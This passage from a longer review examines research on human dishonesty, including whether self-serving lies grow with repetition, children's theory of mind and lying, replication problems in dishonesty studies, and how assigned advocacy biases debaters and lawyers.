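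To test whether people lie more once practice has made lying easier, researchers could have them answer questions face to face, where a hesitant lie might fail. A private die roll would be a worse test, because typing a false 5 takes no more effort than typing a true 2. If 36% of people lied without practice, as in one version of the sender-receiver game, researchers would need about 375 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 46%, compared with the 14 or 16 in the training studies.

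In young children, gaining a skill can lead to more lying. In 2015, Xiao Pan Ding, Henry Wellman and their colleagues studied three-year-olds who did not initially lie in a hiding game. Each child hid a treat and could keep it by misleading an adult about where it was. Some of the children were trained in *theory of mind*, the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and wishes and can hold false beliefs. Others were taught about physical concepts. The children trained in theory of mind began to deceive the adult consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. The children in the comparison group were significantly less likely to lie.

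The training did not ask the children to practise lying, and their earlier honesty was probably not a choice. Children who don't realise that an adult can believe something false can't plan to deceive one. Once they understand this, they can use deception to keep the treat, and they may never have objected to doing so. They may also see misleading the adult as the point of a hiding game, as poker players do with bluffing. The result therefore shows that the children gained an ability, but it doesn't show that they came to care less about honesty. Adults already have this ability, so practising lying is unlikely to change them in the same way.

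It is less clear which part of the ability matters most. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children who understood that other people may want different things and may not know what the child knows lied more later on. Being able to hold back an impulsive response also predicted later lying, but understanding that beliefs can be false did not.

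According to research cited in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, children with a better theory of mind tend to lie more readily and more skilfully in games that tempt them to cheat. But in one study of preschoolers, by Alison O'Connor and Angela Evans, they were less likely to cheat in the first place. This suggests that learning about other minds doesn't weaken children's values. If it did, they should also cheat more, since a child can peek at a hidden toy without thinking about what anyone believes.

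## Whether self-serving lies grow with repetition

In the tests with coloured labels, people lied on an experimenter's instructions and gained nothing by it. People who lie for money may change more, because getting away with one lie could make the next one easier. Psychologists call growth in the size or frequency of a person's lies *escalation*. The best-known evidence for it is a 2016 study by Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot, in which people exaggerated more and more about jars of pennies when they gained from it. Later experiments have found escalation in some situations but not in others, and there does not seem to be a direct replication of the 2016 study.

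### Advice about jars of pennies

Each participant acted as adviser to a partner she had just met, who posed as another volunteer but worked for the experimenters. On each of 60 trials, she looked at a large photograph of one of 30 jars, each shown twice, and advised her partner how much money was in it. The partner, who supposedly saw a smaller photograph briefly, then submitted an estimate for both of them.

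The experimenters told the participant in private that every jar held between £15 and £35 and that the payment rules would change between blocks of 60 trials. They also told her that her partner would always believe that accurate estimates paid best for both of them. The partner therefore had no reason to suspect her of exaggerating.

In one block, accuracy really did pay best for both. The advice people gave in this block served as the baseline:

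size of lie = advice about a jar − average advice about the same jar in the baseline block

A participant who valued a jar at £22 in the baseline block and at £30 when high estimates earned her money would have exaggerated by £8. This comparison let the experimenters measure exaggeration without telling anyone to lie or asking anyone to confess. But honest guesses also vary by a few pounds, so a single difference doesn't prove that someone lied.

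Participants got no feedback, and they knew that the amount at stake varied randomly from jar to jar and that their payment would depend on one randomly chosen trial. It is therefore unlikely that they told bigger lies just because they had got used to small winnings. The table shows how the 55 participants behaved in the other three blocks.

| Effect of a high estimate | Average exaggeration | Change over the block | Correlation between trial number and average lie |
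|---|---|---|---|
| Participant gains, partner loses | £7.11 | Grew (p = 0.001) | 0.66 |
| Both gain | £12.84 | Grew (p = 0.03) | 0.83 |
| Partner gains, participant loses | −£0.16 | No growth (p = 0.79) | −0.23 |

Lies grew with repetition when they helped the liar, whether or not they harmed the partner. They were larger on average when both players gained, so people gave some weight to the partner's interests.

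When lying cost them money, participants hardly lied at all, so the experiment could not show whether such lies grow with repetition. The experimenters therefore ran a second experiment with 25 people, in which a lie could help one player without affecting the other. People told lies that helped only their partner, but these did not grow significantly (p = 0.12), while lies that helped only the liar did (p < 0.001). The difference in growth was significant (p = 0.01). Results were similar in the half of the blocks where low estimates paid best, so people were not just drifting towards higher numbers.

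Some participants may not have believed they had a real partner to deceive. At the end of the second experiment, the experimenters revealed the trick and asked people whether they had suspected it. They excluded the ten of the original 35 who said yes. In the first experiment, they did not ask this so directly and excluded only one person for suspicion. If the same proportion had doubts in that experiment, about 16 of its 55 participants suspected there was nobody to deceive.

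Others may have raised their estimates gradually on purpose, since a partner is more likely to notice a sudden jump. Nobody in the first experiment described this as their strategy. In the second, where participants could pick several strategies from a list, 44% picked gradual exaggeration, compared with 28% for the blocks in which only the partner gained. People who do this are trying to deceive more convincingly, and their attitude to lying may not have changed since the first jar.

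### Why the correlations look so strong

The experimenters calculated the correlations of 0.66 and 0.83 from the average lie on each trial. Averaging over 55 people removes most of the variation in what each person did, so correlations this high don't show that almost everyone lied more with each jar.

Suppose everyone's exaggeration rises by 5p per trial, or about £3 over the block, but also varies randomly from jar to jar with a standard deviation of £8. For any one person, the correlation between trial number and exaggeration would be about 0.11, so trial number would explain roughly 1% of the variation in the size of their lies. Averaging 55 such people would leave the trend at 5p per trial but shrink the random variation to about £1.08, raising the correlation to 0.63.

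The experimenters also calculated a trend for each person, which better shows how individuals changed. In the block where the partner lost, the average trend was about 0.46 standard deviations above zero, judging from the published test statistic. If the trends follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of participants lied more as the block went on.

### A weaker signal from the amygdala

Of the 55 participants, 25 did the task in a brain scanner that measured changes in blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are more active. The experimenters chose where to look using a program that had combined the results of 11,406 earlier scanning studies. It identified places whose activity was especially associated with the word "emotion", mostly in the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that responds to emotionally important events.

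The experimenters expected this region to respond less as lying became familiar, much as it does when people see the same unpleasant picture repeatedly. Because the lies were growing, they tested whether a lie of a given size produced a bigger response early in the block than late. It did when the lie helped the participant at the partner's expense (p = 0.027), but not when it cost the participant money. Activity in the region did not simply decline with time, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

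The experimenters also divided the brain response on each trial by the size of the lie, giving a response per pound of exaggeration. When this figure fell from one trial to the next, the following lie tended to be larger (p = 0.021). The result usually disappeared when they matched one person's scans with another person's behaviour.

This is still a correlation, because nobody altered the amygdala's signal to see whether people would then lie more. A participant who has stopped caring about the partner, for example, may both respond less to her own lies and tell bigger ones. The calculation could also create a link even if the amygdala's response had no influence on lying, because the size of the current lie helps determine both the response per pound and the growth of the next lie.

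In a 1964 experiment, Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané tried to change arousal directly by giving students either a drug that dampens bodily arousal or a placebo. Garrett and his co-authors report that students who responded to the drug were twice as likely to cheat in an exam as those who took the placebo. This is closer to a test of cause and effect, but leaving out the students who did not respond to the drug meant the groups were no longer fully random.

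Even if the weaker signal does encourage bigger lies, participants may not have felt less guilty. The amygdala also responds to new, frightening and pleasant things, so they could have become less excited or less afraid of being caught. The experimenters thought pleasure was an unlikely explanation, because a region more closely linked to it did not show the same pattern. But they described the idea that participants' emotional response had weakened as speculation, and they did not ask people how guilty they felt from one jar to the next.

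### Raising the temptation gradually

The rules of the penny-jar task stayed the same within each block, but in other experiments the temptation grew. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) compared people whose rewards or opportunities for cheating increased step by step with people who faced the full temptation all at once. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reports that the step-by-step groups cheated more at the end, when both groups faced the same incentives.

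In one of these experiments, dots flashed up on both sides of a line and people said which side had more. Choosing one particular side paid more, whether or not it was correct. Over 50 rounds, some participants got more and more chances to cheat, while others got chances only in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed the data from 92 people and found that 26% of the first group (about 12 people) gave the better-paid answer every time at the end, compared with 7% of the second (about 3 people).

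This comes close to randomly assigning some people to practise self-serving lies. But the second group also had only five quick rounds to notice that false answers paid, and some of them might have cheated just as much with a little more time.

Welsh and colleagues thought that gradual change made it easier for people to excuse their cheating, for example by telling themselves that an occasional wrong answer is no big deal. They interrupted the task shortly before the end to measure such excuses, which were more common in the gradual group and were associated with more cheating. But everyone whom Reeck and Ariely classed as a constant cheater had started cheating before the interruption, so the excuses may have resulted from the cheating.

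Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the reverse for bribery, in experiments where players competing for a contract could bribe an official. Players were more likely to offer a serious bribe when they could do so immediately than when they had to begin with a smaller favour, although the payoffs were the same. A single large bribe may be easier to excuse than a series of corrupt acts, or the smaller favour may have made players notice that they were moving towards serious bribery. People can therefore be seriously dishonest without working up to it, and a small dishonest act does not always lead to a larger one.

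### Dice, with and without a partner

People who report private die rolls do not reliably lie more over time. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had 40 people report 90 rolls each for money while remembering strings of letters. Honest reports should average 3.5, but these averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, a fall that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.24 to roughly zero, so a substantial rise is very unlikely in this group.

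Reis and colleagues suspected that people had lost interest in lying as their winnings added up. Winnings could not add up in the penny-jar task, where only one trial counted. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 46 people, paying for every roll in one half and for a single random roll in the other. Lying did not change significantly over time under either rule, and a third experiment with 66 people found no change either. The researchers note that remembering letters may have hidden some escalation. There was also little lying in the second experiment, so small changes would have been hard to detect.

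*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different method. Participants rolled a virtual die 20 times and wrote down the results, while the computer secretly recorded the actual rolls to detect false reports. Lying rose over the rounds, as in the penny-jar study, when one random round counted for payment, but it rose and then fell when every round counted. Each group had 38 people.

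These results are less clear than they look. Wu and colleagues fitted curves to the group's average lying in each round and made them start from zero before the first round, so the curves had to rise at first if anyone lied at all. A separate analysis found that the two groups changed differently over the rounds, but irregular ups and downs could also produce that result.

Their second experiment casts doubt on the payment rule as an explanation. One group of 65 people earned money from every round and received no basic fee, much like the group whose lying rose and then fell in the first experiment, but this time the fitted curve rose to the end. These participants also kept a running total of their pay and rated their satisfaction with it every five rounds, which may have affected their lying. However, Wu and colleagues found no significant variation in lying from round to round in the second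 experiment (p = 0.20).

Lying seems more likely to grow with repetition when a partner joins in. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2021) had pairs of students sit face to face and roll one die each, 45 times. Both earned money if they reported the same number, and hidden cameras recorded the real rolls. In the 30 pairs, more people lied as the trials went on, but the 27 people who rolled both dice alone showed no significant trend. Du and colleagues think that partners learned to trust each other. If so, lying grew because people became more confident that their partner would cooperate, and practising alone would not have the same effect.

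Daniel Effron and colleagues reported in 2015 that people cheated more when they knew they had reached their final opportunity, apparently because they did not want to regret missing it. An experimenter who compares only the first and last trials could mistake this for gradual escalation. In the penny-jar study, however, the average lie grew throughout the block, so a final burst cannot fully explain the increase.

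### From some lies to constant lying

Reeck and Ariely tested whether people who cheat occasionally eventually start cheating every time. In their first experiment, 36 students did 100 trials of the dot task, earning 5 cents whenever they said the right side had more dots and 0.5 cents whenever they said the left. The researchers counted a student as a constant cheater if she gave the better-paid answer on the last tenth of the trials where it was false and on all the trials in between. 53% of the students became constant cheaters. In a second experiment, with 78 students, 19% did.

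A person can meet the definition without changing their behaviour. In the first experiment, the last tenth contained about five tempting trials. Someone who cheated at random on 80% of tempting trials throughout would cheat on all of the last five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In the second experiment, at least one person had been cheating since the first trial.

Reeck and Ariely also applied the definition to the 25 people scanned in Garrett's study. They classed 52% as constant cheaters when lying harmed the partner, 72% when it helped both players and 8% when it cost the liar money. The same person could meet the definition in one block but not another, so whatever had changed did not carry over to every new situation.

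A reanalysis of an experiment by Eesha Sharma and colleagues (2014) gives better evidence of change, because people did the dot task four times. Before each round, a rigged slot machine always took $2.50 from some participants and gave $2.50 to the others. The share of constant cheaters rose from 38% in the first round to 66% in the fourth among the losers, and from 19% to 26% among the winners. Repetition alone therefore seems to have had little effect. The losers also had a growing reason to cheat, because they had lost more money by each new round.

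Constant cheaters generally knew that their answers were false and apparently had not come to approve of cheating. In a third experiment, with 79 people, they rated their own behaviour as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they judged constant cheating about as harshly as the others did. However, they expected to feel less ashamed if they stole paper from work.

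Constant cheating was also easy to discourage. In the same experiment, half the participants saw a running total of their earnings and half saw how often they had answered "left" and "right". Of those who saw their earnings, 45% became constant cheaters, compared with 10% of those who saw their answers. In the second experiment, people could choose to be paid equally for both answers in a further round. A third of the constant cheaters did so, although it would cost them money, and people who chose equal pay no longer favoured one answer.

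### Writing excuses for a lie

Researchers have also tested whether people become more dishonest after arguing that a dishonest act is acceptable. This resembles the essays on tuition fees, except that the subject is dishonesty. Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, asked people to imagine a business dinner at which they had paid €10 of a €40 bill. Some imagined then claiming €10 from their employer, and others imagined claiming the full €40. Regardless of their own opinion, each person had to argue as convincingly as possible either that claiming the full bill was fine or that it was wrong.

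Participants then said how likely they would be to claim too much after another dinner. Those who had defended the false claim scored about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had condemned it. A second experiment, about keeping too much change from a shop, found a gap of about a third of a point on a four-point scale. There was no neutral essay for comparison, so the gap may have arisen because condemning dishonesty made people more honest, not because defending it made them less honest. Participants also only predicted what they would do.

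The third experiment measured real lies. Each of 109 students saw ten ways to divide €50 with another player and sent that player a message saying which one would earn the other player the most. Only one of the possible messages was true. The students then argued either that sending an untruthful message was acceptable or that it was not, and sent another message to a new player.

In the first round 85% lied, most often by recommending a nearly equal split that slightly favoured themselves. Of those who lied, 68% sent the same lie in the second round, and everyone who had been honest stayed honest. The share of honest messages rose from 15% to 19%. Mulder and van Dijk describe repeating the same lie as a form of escalation, but if escalation means growth, repeating the same lie is consistency.

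The assigned arguments had no overall effect on whether lies grew (p = 0.62). They seemed to matter more for students who said that being moral was less important to them, but the effect in that group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arguing for dishonesty on request may affect what people say they would do without changing what they do a few minutes later. But the study used only one second message, which is a limited test, and it could have missed a small effect.

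### How reliable is research on dishonesty?

Published research on dishonesty has serious problems. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 statistical results from 99 articles and found that 193 were significant at the usual 5% level. Many were only just significant, which suggests that researchers or journals left out weaker results. He estimated that exact repetitions of the significant studies would produce a significant result again only 38% of the time (95% interval 26% to 49%).

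Bartoš also estimated that only 8.2% of all the tests researchers had run, published or not, would have been significant, or 82 out of every 1,000. If tests of real effects always gave a significant result, about 34 of those 82 results would be real, and the other 48 would be false alarms from 966 tests of effects that do not exist. In this worst case, 59% of the significant results would be false, but that figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 22% to 100%.

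The articles all appeared before 2019 and came from the collection that Gerlach and colleagues had pooled. Bartoš stresses that the figures describe the literature as a whole and cannot show whether a particular study is sound. They are still a reason to want independent replications before relying on any one result.

A famous finding about cheating failed to replicate. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer number puzzles than people who had recalled books they read at school (d = 0.48). They proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, so a moral reminder should stop them. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes a repeat of the experiment, with 4,674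 people from 19 laboratories in the main analysis. Those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The replication did not directly test whether lies grow with repetition, but it shows that a widely cited result from one laboratory may be weak evidence.

Bartoš also mentions allegations of fraud and several retractions. In 2021 a journal retracted a paper on honesty pledges by Ariely and four co-authors because someone had apparently fabricated data in it. Ariely has denied falsifying any data. Garrett collected the data for the penny-jar study and analysed them with Sharot.

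Bartoš suggests giving more weight to large samples and to results with p-values below 0.001. The main behavioural result of the penny-jar study comes close to that level, and the second experiment supports it. The brain results are weaker, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.03 from only 25 people. The claim that people exaggerated more over the 60 trials is therefore more likely to be true than the claim that declining activity in the amygdala caused it.

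A direct replication could be inexpensive, since the behaviour can be studied without a scanner. With about 150 people, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a trend half as strong as the original. Researchers could also use the jars to test whether lying on request makes people more willing to lie for their own benefit. Half the participants would first spend a session giving false answers on instruction, while the other half gave true ones, and everyone would then advise a partner about the jars. With about 175 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.3 in how much the groups exaggerated.

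## Debaters and lawyers who are assigned a side

Most of the volunteers who wrote essays against their own views did so once, for a few minutes. Debaters and lawyers argue assigned positions for years, so the effects of advocacy should be clearer in them.

A survey of working lawyers cannot show whether advocacy changes their beliefs, because people usually choose causes they already favour. A prosecutor who thinks most defendants are guilty may have formed that view at work, or may have become a prosecutor because she already held it. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, note that lawyers often choose their field, their side within it, their firm and their clients. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) found that lawyers' predictions about their own cases tended to favour their own side. But a lawyer who takes only cases she thinks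 are strong will accept some weak ones by mistake, so she will overrate some of her cases even if advocacy has no effect on her.

If chance decides who speaks for which side, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average beforehand, so any later gap comes from the assignment. Researchers can also tell that a group is wrong without knowing the right answer. Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that when two such groups differ systematically in their predictions of the same event, at least one group must be wrong.

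Random assignment also means that some people get the side they would have picked anyway, so these studies measure the effect of assigned advocacy in general, not just of arguing against one's own view.

### Four debating competitions

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at competitions in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and at two later online competitions run by debating societies in Amsterdam and London. Most were students, and the debaters had more than two years' experience on average. They filled in 4,854 surveys on 19 motions, such as whether to break up technology companies and whether to revoke the citizenship of people who join terrorist groups.

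In each debate, two teams of two argued for the motion (the proposition) and two against it (the opposition). The organisers assigned sides at random, and teams had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing research. The debaters answered a baseline survey before the first round. In each round they answered a second survey after preparing but before anyone spoke, and a third after the hour-long debate but before the judges announced the result. The second survey measures the effect of preparing a case before the debater has defended it in public.

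The surveys measured three things. The first was belief in facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. The second was confidence in the case, measured by asking debaters how likely the proposition was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. The question excluded the debater's own room so that her opinion of her own skill would not affect her answer. The third was how debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side of the motion, choosing from nine possible splits.

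The researchers paid for accurate probabilities with a chance of winning a prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true has a 79% chance of winning the prize if she says 70%, and a 75% chance if she says 90%. She therefore does best by stating what she believes.

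At baseline, the two sides gave the same answers about the facts. The table shows how far apart their answers were later. A positive number means that each side leaned towards its own case.

| Gap between the sides | After preparing (95% interval) | After the debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (percentage points) | 7.2 (5.1 to 9.2) | 5.1 (2.6 to 7.5) |
| Confidence in the case (percentage points) | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.8) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.5) |
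| Donations (steps on the nine-step scale) | 0.10 (−0.09 to 0.29) | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) |

Fifteen minutes of preparation was thus enough to change what debaters thought was true. The first gaps were 0.26 standard deviations for facts and 0.23 for confidence. These gaps are between people preparing opposite cases, whereas the effect of the essays on tuition fees (d = 0.26) was measured against a neutral essay, so the similar figures don't mean that the effects were of similar size. At the online competitions, judges with no side to defend answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between those of the two sides. The typical debater therefore moved by only about half the gap, or three or four percentage points.

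Averaged over the three measures, the effect was also only about 21% of the average in earlier laboratory studies of people who had to persuade or negotiate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured large effects and that laboratory researchers have picked topics with much room for bias. The effect varied by motion. Factual beliefs about private military companies shifted more than three times as much as the average, while for a couple of motions there was no shift in the expected direction.

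The debaters had an advantage over most laboratory volunteers because they knew that their side was drawn at random, which is no evidence of the motion's merits. A volunteer asked to defend a position may suppose that the experimenter chose it because it is sound, and could reasonably take that as evidence for it.

The debaters' biased search for arguments explains some of the result. After preparing, they could list almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. The researchers did not control how many arguments anyone found, so these percentages depend on assumptions the experiment could not test.

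### After the debate, and for ten times the money

After the debaters had listened to the other side for an hour, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed slightly and the gap in confidence had widened slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only online, where the gap beforehand had been 6.9 points. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller fall.

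Online, the number of arguments debaters could give for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. They had listened to the other side and learned more of its case, but were no more inclined to accept it.

The shift lasted at least overnight. On the second day of the online competitions, debaters answered the baseline factual questions again. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates, although people had since argued about other subjects and might have wanted to repeat their original answers.

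To test whether higher stakes made people more careful, the researchers randomly set the prize for accuracy at €5 or €50 online. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of 1. So there is no sign that the larger prize reduced the bias about facts, and its effect on confidence is unclear.

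This is a weaker test than "tenfold incentives" suggests. Honest answers give debaters the best chance of the prize, but small exaggerations barely reduce it, because the payment formula subtracts only the square of the error. A debater who adds seven percentage points to her real estimate lowers her chance of winning by only half a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents when the prize is €50. The result therefore doesn't rule out that some debaters were still speaking for their side when they answered. But they had little to gain by doing so, and after the debate they described the balance of arguments as slightly less favourable to their own side than before, which someone refusing to admit defeat would be unlikely to do.

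### The donations

In their 2019 working paper, which covered only Munich and Rotterdam, Schwardmann and colleagues reported as a third headline result that debaters became more willing to give to charities that suited their side. This would have been important, because giving money away suggests a change in what people value as well as in what they think is true.

The result weakened once the online competitions were added. Before the debate, the gap was 0.28 of a step at the first two competitions, which was barely statistically significant, and −0.02 at the online ones. The combined figure in the table can't be distinguished from zero. After the debate, the combined gap was a fifth of a step, also barely significant. The published abstract covers factual beliefs and confidence but not donations.

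The researchers think online debaters may have rushed the donation question, which was the last and most complicated. This is plausible, since supervision was looser online and the effect reappeared after the debate, when people had more time. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. When they left out the 73 debaters who had skipped a survey, the gap rose to 0.14 but was still not significant.

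### Law students after 40 minutes

Spamann studied a class exercise at two leading American law schools. Over six semesters, 391 students took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing of *U.S. v. Newman*, a real case in which an appeal court had overturned a fund manager's conviction for insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for Newman and one was the judge. Afterwards the students predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win.

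Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for Newman and 40% of the judges. The gap between the two groups of advocates was 30 percentage points (95% interval about 19 to 41). In five of the six semesters, students had known their roles for at most about 40 minutes. In the other, they had known for five days, and the gap was almost the same (29 points).

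The 30-point gap is not directly comparable to the debaters' six or seven points, because the students had to name a winner. A student whose estimate moved only from 48% to 52% would have named the other side. Spamann also notes that the result is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

In the last two semesters, half the students first saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among those who saw the reminder and 31 among those who didn't see it but had also received their roles in class. The reminder did not detectably help, but only 51 advocates saw it and the interval for their gap runs from about zero to 52 points, so it could still have reduced the bias considerably.

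Eigen and Listokin had already found a similar bias in people who had prepared for much longer. They surveyed students at four American law schools after moot-court competitions, in which students argue invented appeals before judges. According to Spamann, the students had spent a median of more than 30 hours on the case, and three of the schools had assigned sides effectively at random, as far as the researchers knew. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been given.

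Legal writing instructors rated the more overconfident students as worse advocates, which seems to contradict the idea that people deceive themselves to persuade others better. Debaters scored slightly higher when their baseline beliefs happened to suit their assigned side, although the result was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The debating study compared each person's scores across rounds, so differences in talent cannot explain its result. In the moot courts, weaker students may simply have been worse at both arguing and judging a case. Neither finding is strong enough to show whether believing a case helps an advocate win it.

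### Judging a man before defending him

*The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people in the United States. In the first, people read about Harrison, a company's finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Some were told that he had done it and others that hackers had framed him. Each person then played his prosecutor or defence lawyer in a simple computer game. The defence "disproved" evidence by pressing the space bar to remove the word "guilty" from the screen, and the prosecution did the same with "innocent". The five best players in each role would earn $10.

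The main measure was how far people thought each of Harrison's past acts, such as carrying an old woman's groceries upstairs or stealing a bicycle, reflected his "true self", his deepest and most essential nature. Defence lawyers thought his good deeds reflected it much better than his bad ones, while prosecutors thought his bad deeds reflected it slightly better. Their assigned role affected these ratings about twice as much as whether they had read that he was guilty.

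The assigned role also changed beliefs about guilt and punishment over the course of the ten experiments. To test beliefs about guilt, the researchers needed cases with some doubt. In one experiment, software had estimated a 60% chance that Harrison was the robber in a blurry security film. In this experiment and another, players were told that they could play their part only if they guessed correctly whether he was guilty, which gave them a reason to look at the evidence fairly.

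Several of the experiments tested which part of advocacy causes the bias. In one, everybody knew that Harrison was innocent. Some people learned the prosecutor's rules because they were about to play the prosecutor, and others learned the same rules only for a memory test. The memory-test group thought Harrison's good deeds reflected his character better than his bad ones, but the future prosecutors did not. Knowing what a prosecutor does was therefore not enough to cause the bias, and people had to expect to do it themselves.

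Another experiment separated what advocates were trying to achieve from what they expected to say. Interrogators had to get a confession by making Harrison like and trust them, while his lawyers had to keep him quiet by making him afraid and ashamed. The interrogators still thought worse of him than his lawyers did. If people just came to believe the sort of thing they expected to say, the interrogators should have thought better of him than the lawyers did.

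The last two experiments each used 200 practising lawyers. They imagined being hired by one side in a lawsuit in which a chemical company, Ineos, was suing a former employee, Harrison West, for $8.5 million over trade secrets in a book he had written. In the first of these, the lawyers also wrote about what they would find fulfilling in the job, and then judged West. They never argued for either side. In the second, lawyers who correctly guessed whether West had stolen the secrets entered a lottery for $200.

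The table gives the rating of good deeds minus the rating of bad deeds. The effect sizes were converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People on his side | People against him | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud trial, lay people | 2.4 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Fraud trial, lay people warned about bias | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| Trade secrets, lawyers | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
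| Trade secrets, lawyers with $200 lottery | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

The lawyers' training clearly did not make them immune, but it's harder to say whether it helped, because the lawyers and lay people judged different cases.

Melnikoff (2020), in *Reporting Summary*, reports that the researchers excluded 593 people, 16% of the total, for failing attention checks. Some of these checks came after people had learned their role, so the exclusions could have made the groups slightly less comparable. The effects are probably too large and consistent to be explained by this.

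### What "automatic" means

Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic rather than controllable. Psychologists use "automatic" to mean that a process starts without intention, runs without awareness, needs little attention, or continues when the person tries to stop it. A process can have one of these properties without the others. Lawyers have most reason to worry if they can't stop the bias, because their profession assumes that they can argue for a client and still judge the case fairly.

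The experiments give good evidence that the bias is unintended. It appeared before people had argued anything, and nobody had asked them to form a view that suited their role. It also appeared in the experiment where participants read that their role might bias them and that they could win only by judging Harrison accurately, even after the researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about this.

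That shows that a warning and a reward did not remove the bias, but it doesn't show that people can't control it. In both pairs of experiments in the table, the difference was smaller when people had a reason to be accurate, and among lay people it was half as large. The researchers ran the two experiments on lay people almost two years apart and with somewhat different procedures, so the warning may not be the reason, and the decline among the lawyers could easily be chance. Still, the figures are compatible with people controlling some of the bias when they try.

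The rewards were also an imperfect test. Nobody can check what a man's true self is like, so participants may have doubted that an accurate answer existed. The lawyers' lottery depended only on their guess about the theft, not on their ratings of West's character. The experiments also did not test whether the bias depends on attention, for instance by giving some participants a second task at the same time.

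The best evidence that the bias can be controlled is that two studies eliminated it. In the first, an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1997) that Spamann describes, people on opposite sides of a legal dispute wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. In the second, Mark Schweizer (2018) had people estimate the strength of each piece of evidence separately and then showed them what their estimates implied. None of these people were lawyers, and the questions were about facts rather than law. Still, it makes sense that listing weaknesses would help more than being told to be neutral, because it gives people the specific task of searching for reasons they had left out.

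The evidence therefore fits "hard to avoid by good intentions" better than "automatic". Debating judges, many of whom had been debaters, seem to know about the problem already. At the online competitions, they predicted that the two sides would differ by 10.5 points in factual beliefs and 7.7 in confidence, close to the actual differences of 7.8 and 7.2.

### The dispute over debating both sides

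American debate teachers were arguing about how being assigned a side affects students long before anyone ran these experiments. College debaters spent a year on one national topic and switched sides from round to round. In 1954 the topic was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China, and several colleges, including the military academies at West Point and Annapolis, refused to let their students argue in favour.

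Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, made the best-known case against having students argue both sides in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957). He held that a public speech is a public commitment, so a student should study and discuss a question until she knows where she stands, and then speak only for that side. He argued that someone who speaks for a proposal in the morning and against it in the afternoon misrepresents her opinion at least once, and he feared that this taught insincerity. Theodore Roosevelt had complained of the same thing in his autobiography. He wanted colleges to produce young men with convictions, not men who could argue for right or wrong as their interests required.

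Nicholas Cripe and George Dell were among those who replied. Defenders of the practice said that a tournament is an exercise in which judges assess the arguing and nobody takes a speech as a statement of the speaker's beliefs. They also expected that having to make the best case for both sides would help students understand their opponents and reach sounder opinions. In 1964 Donald Klopf and James McCroskey declared the controversy over, after a survey in which most debate coaches considered the practice ethical. The coaches were not neutral, however, because their own teams regularly switched sides.

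The defenders were right that debaters are not lying in tournaments, where speeches are performative assertions. Murphy's objection is stronger when the audience is the general public, who may not know that debaters are assigned their sides.

His fear about character and the defenders' hope for fairer judgement are both claims about cause and effect. Some evidence supports the hope. David and Roger Johnson developed a classroom method in which pairs of students argue one side, swap and argue the other, and then write a joint report. They found that these students understood the opposing view more accurately than students who had only debated one side or studied alone. However, the students also had to reach agreement, so the benefit may have come as much from cooperating as from swapping sides.

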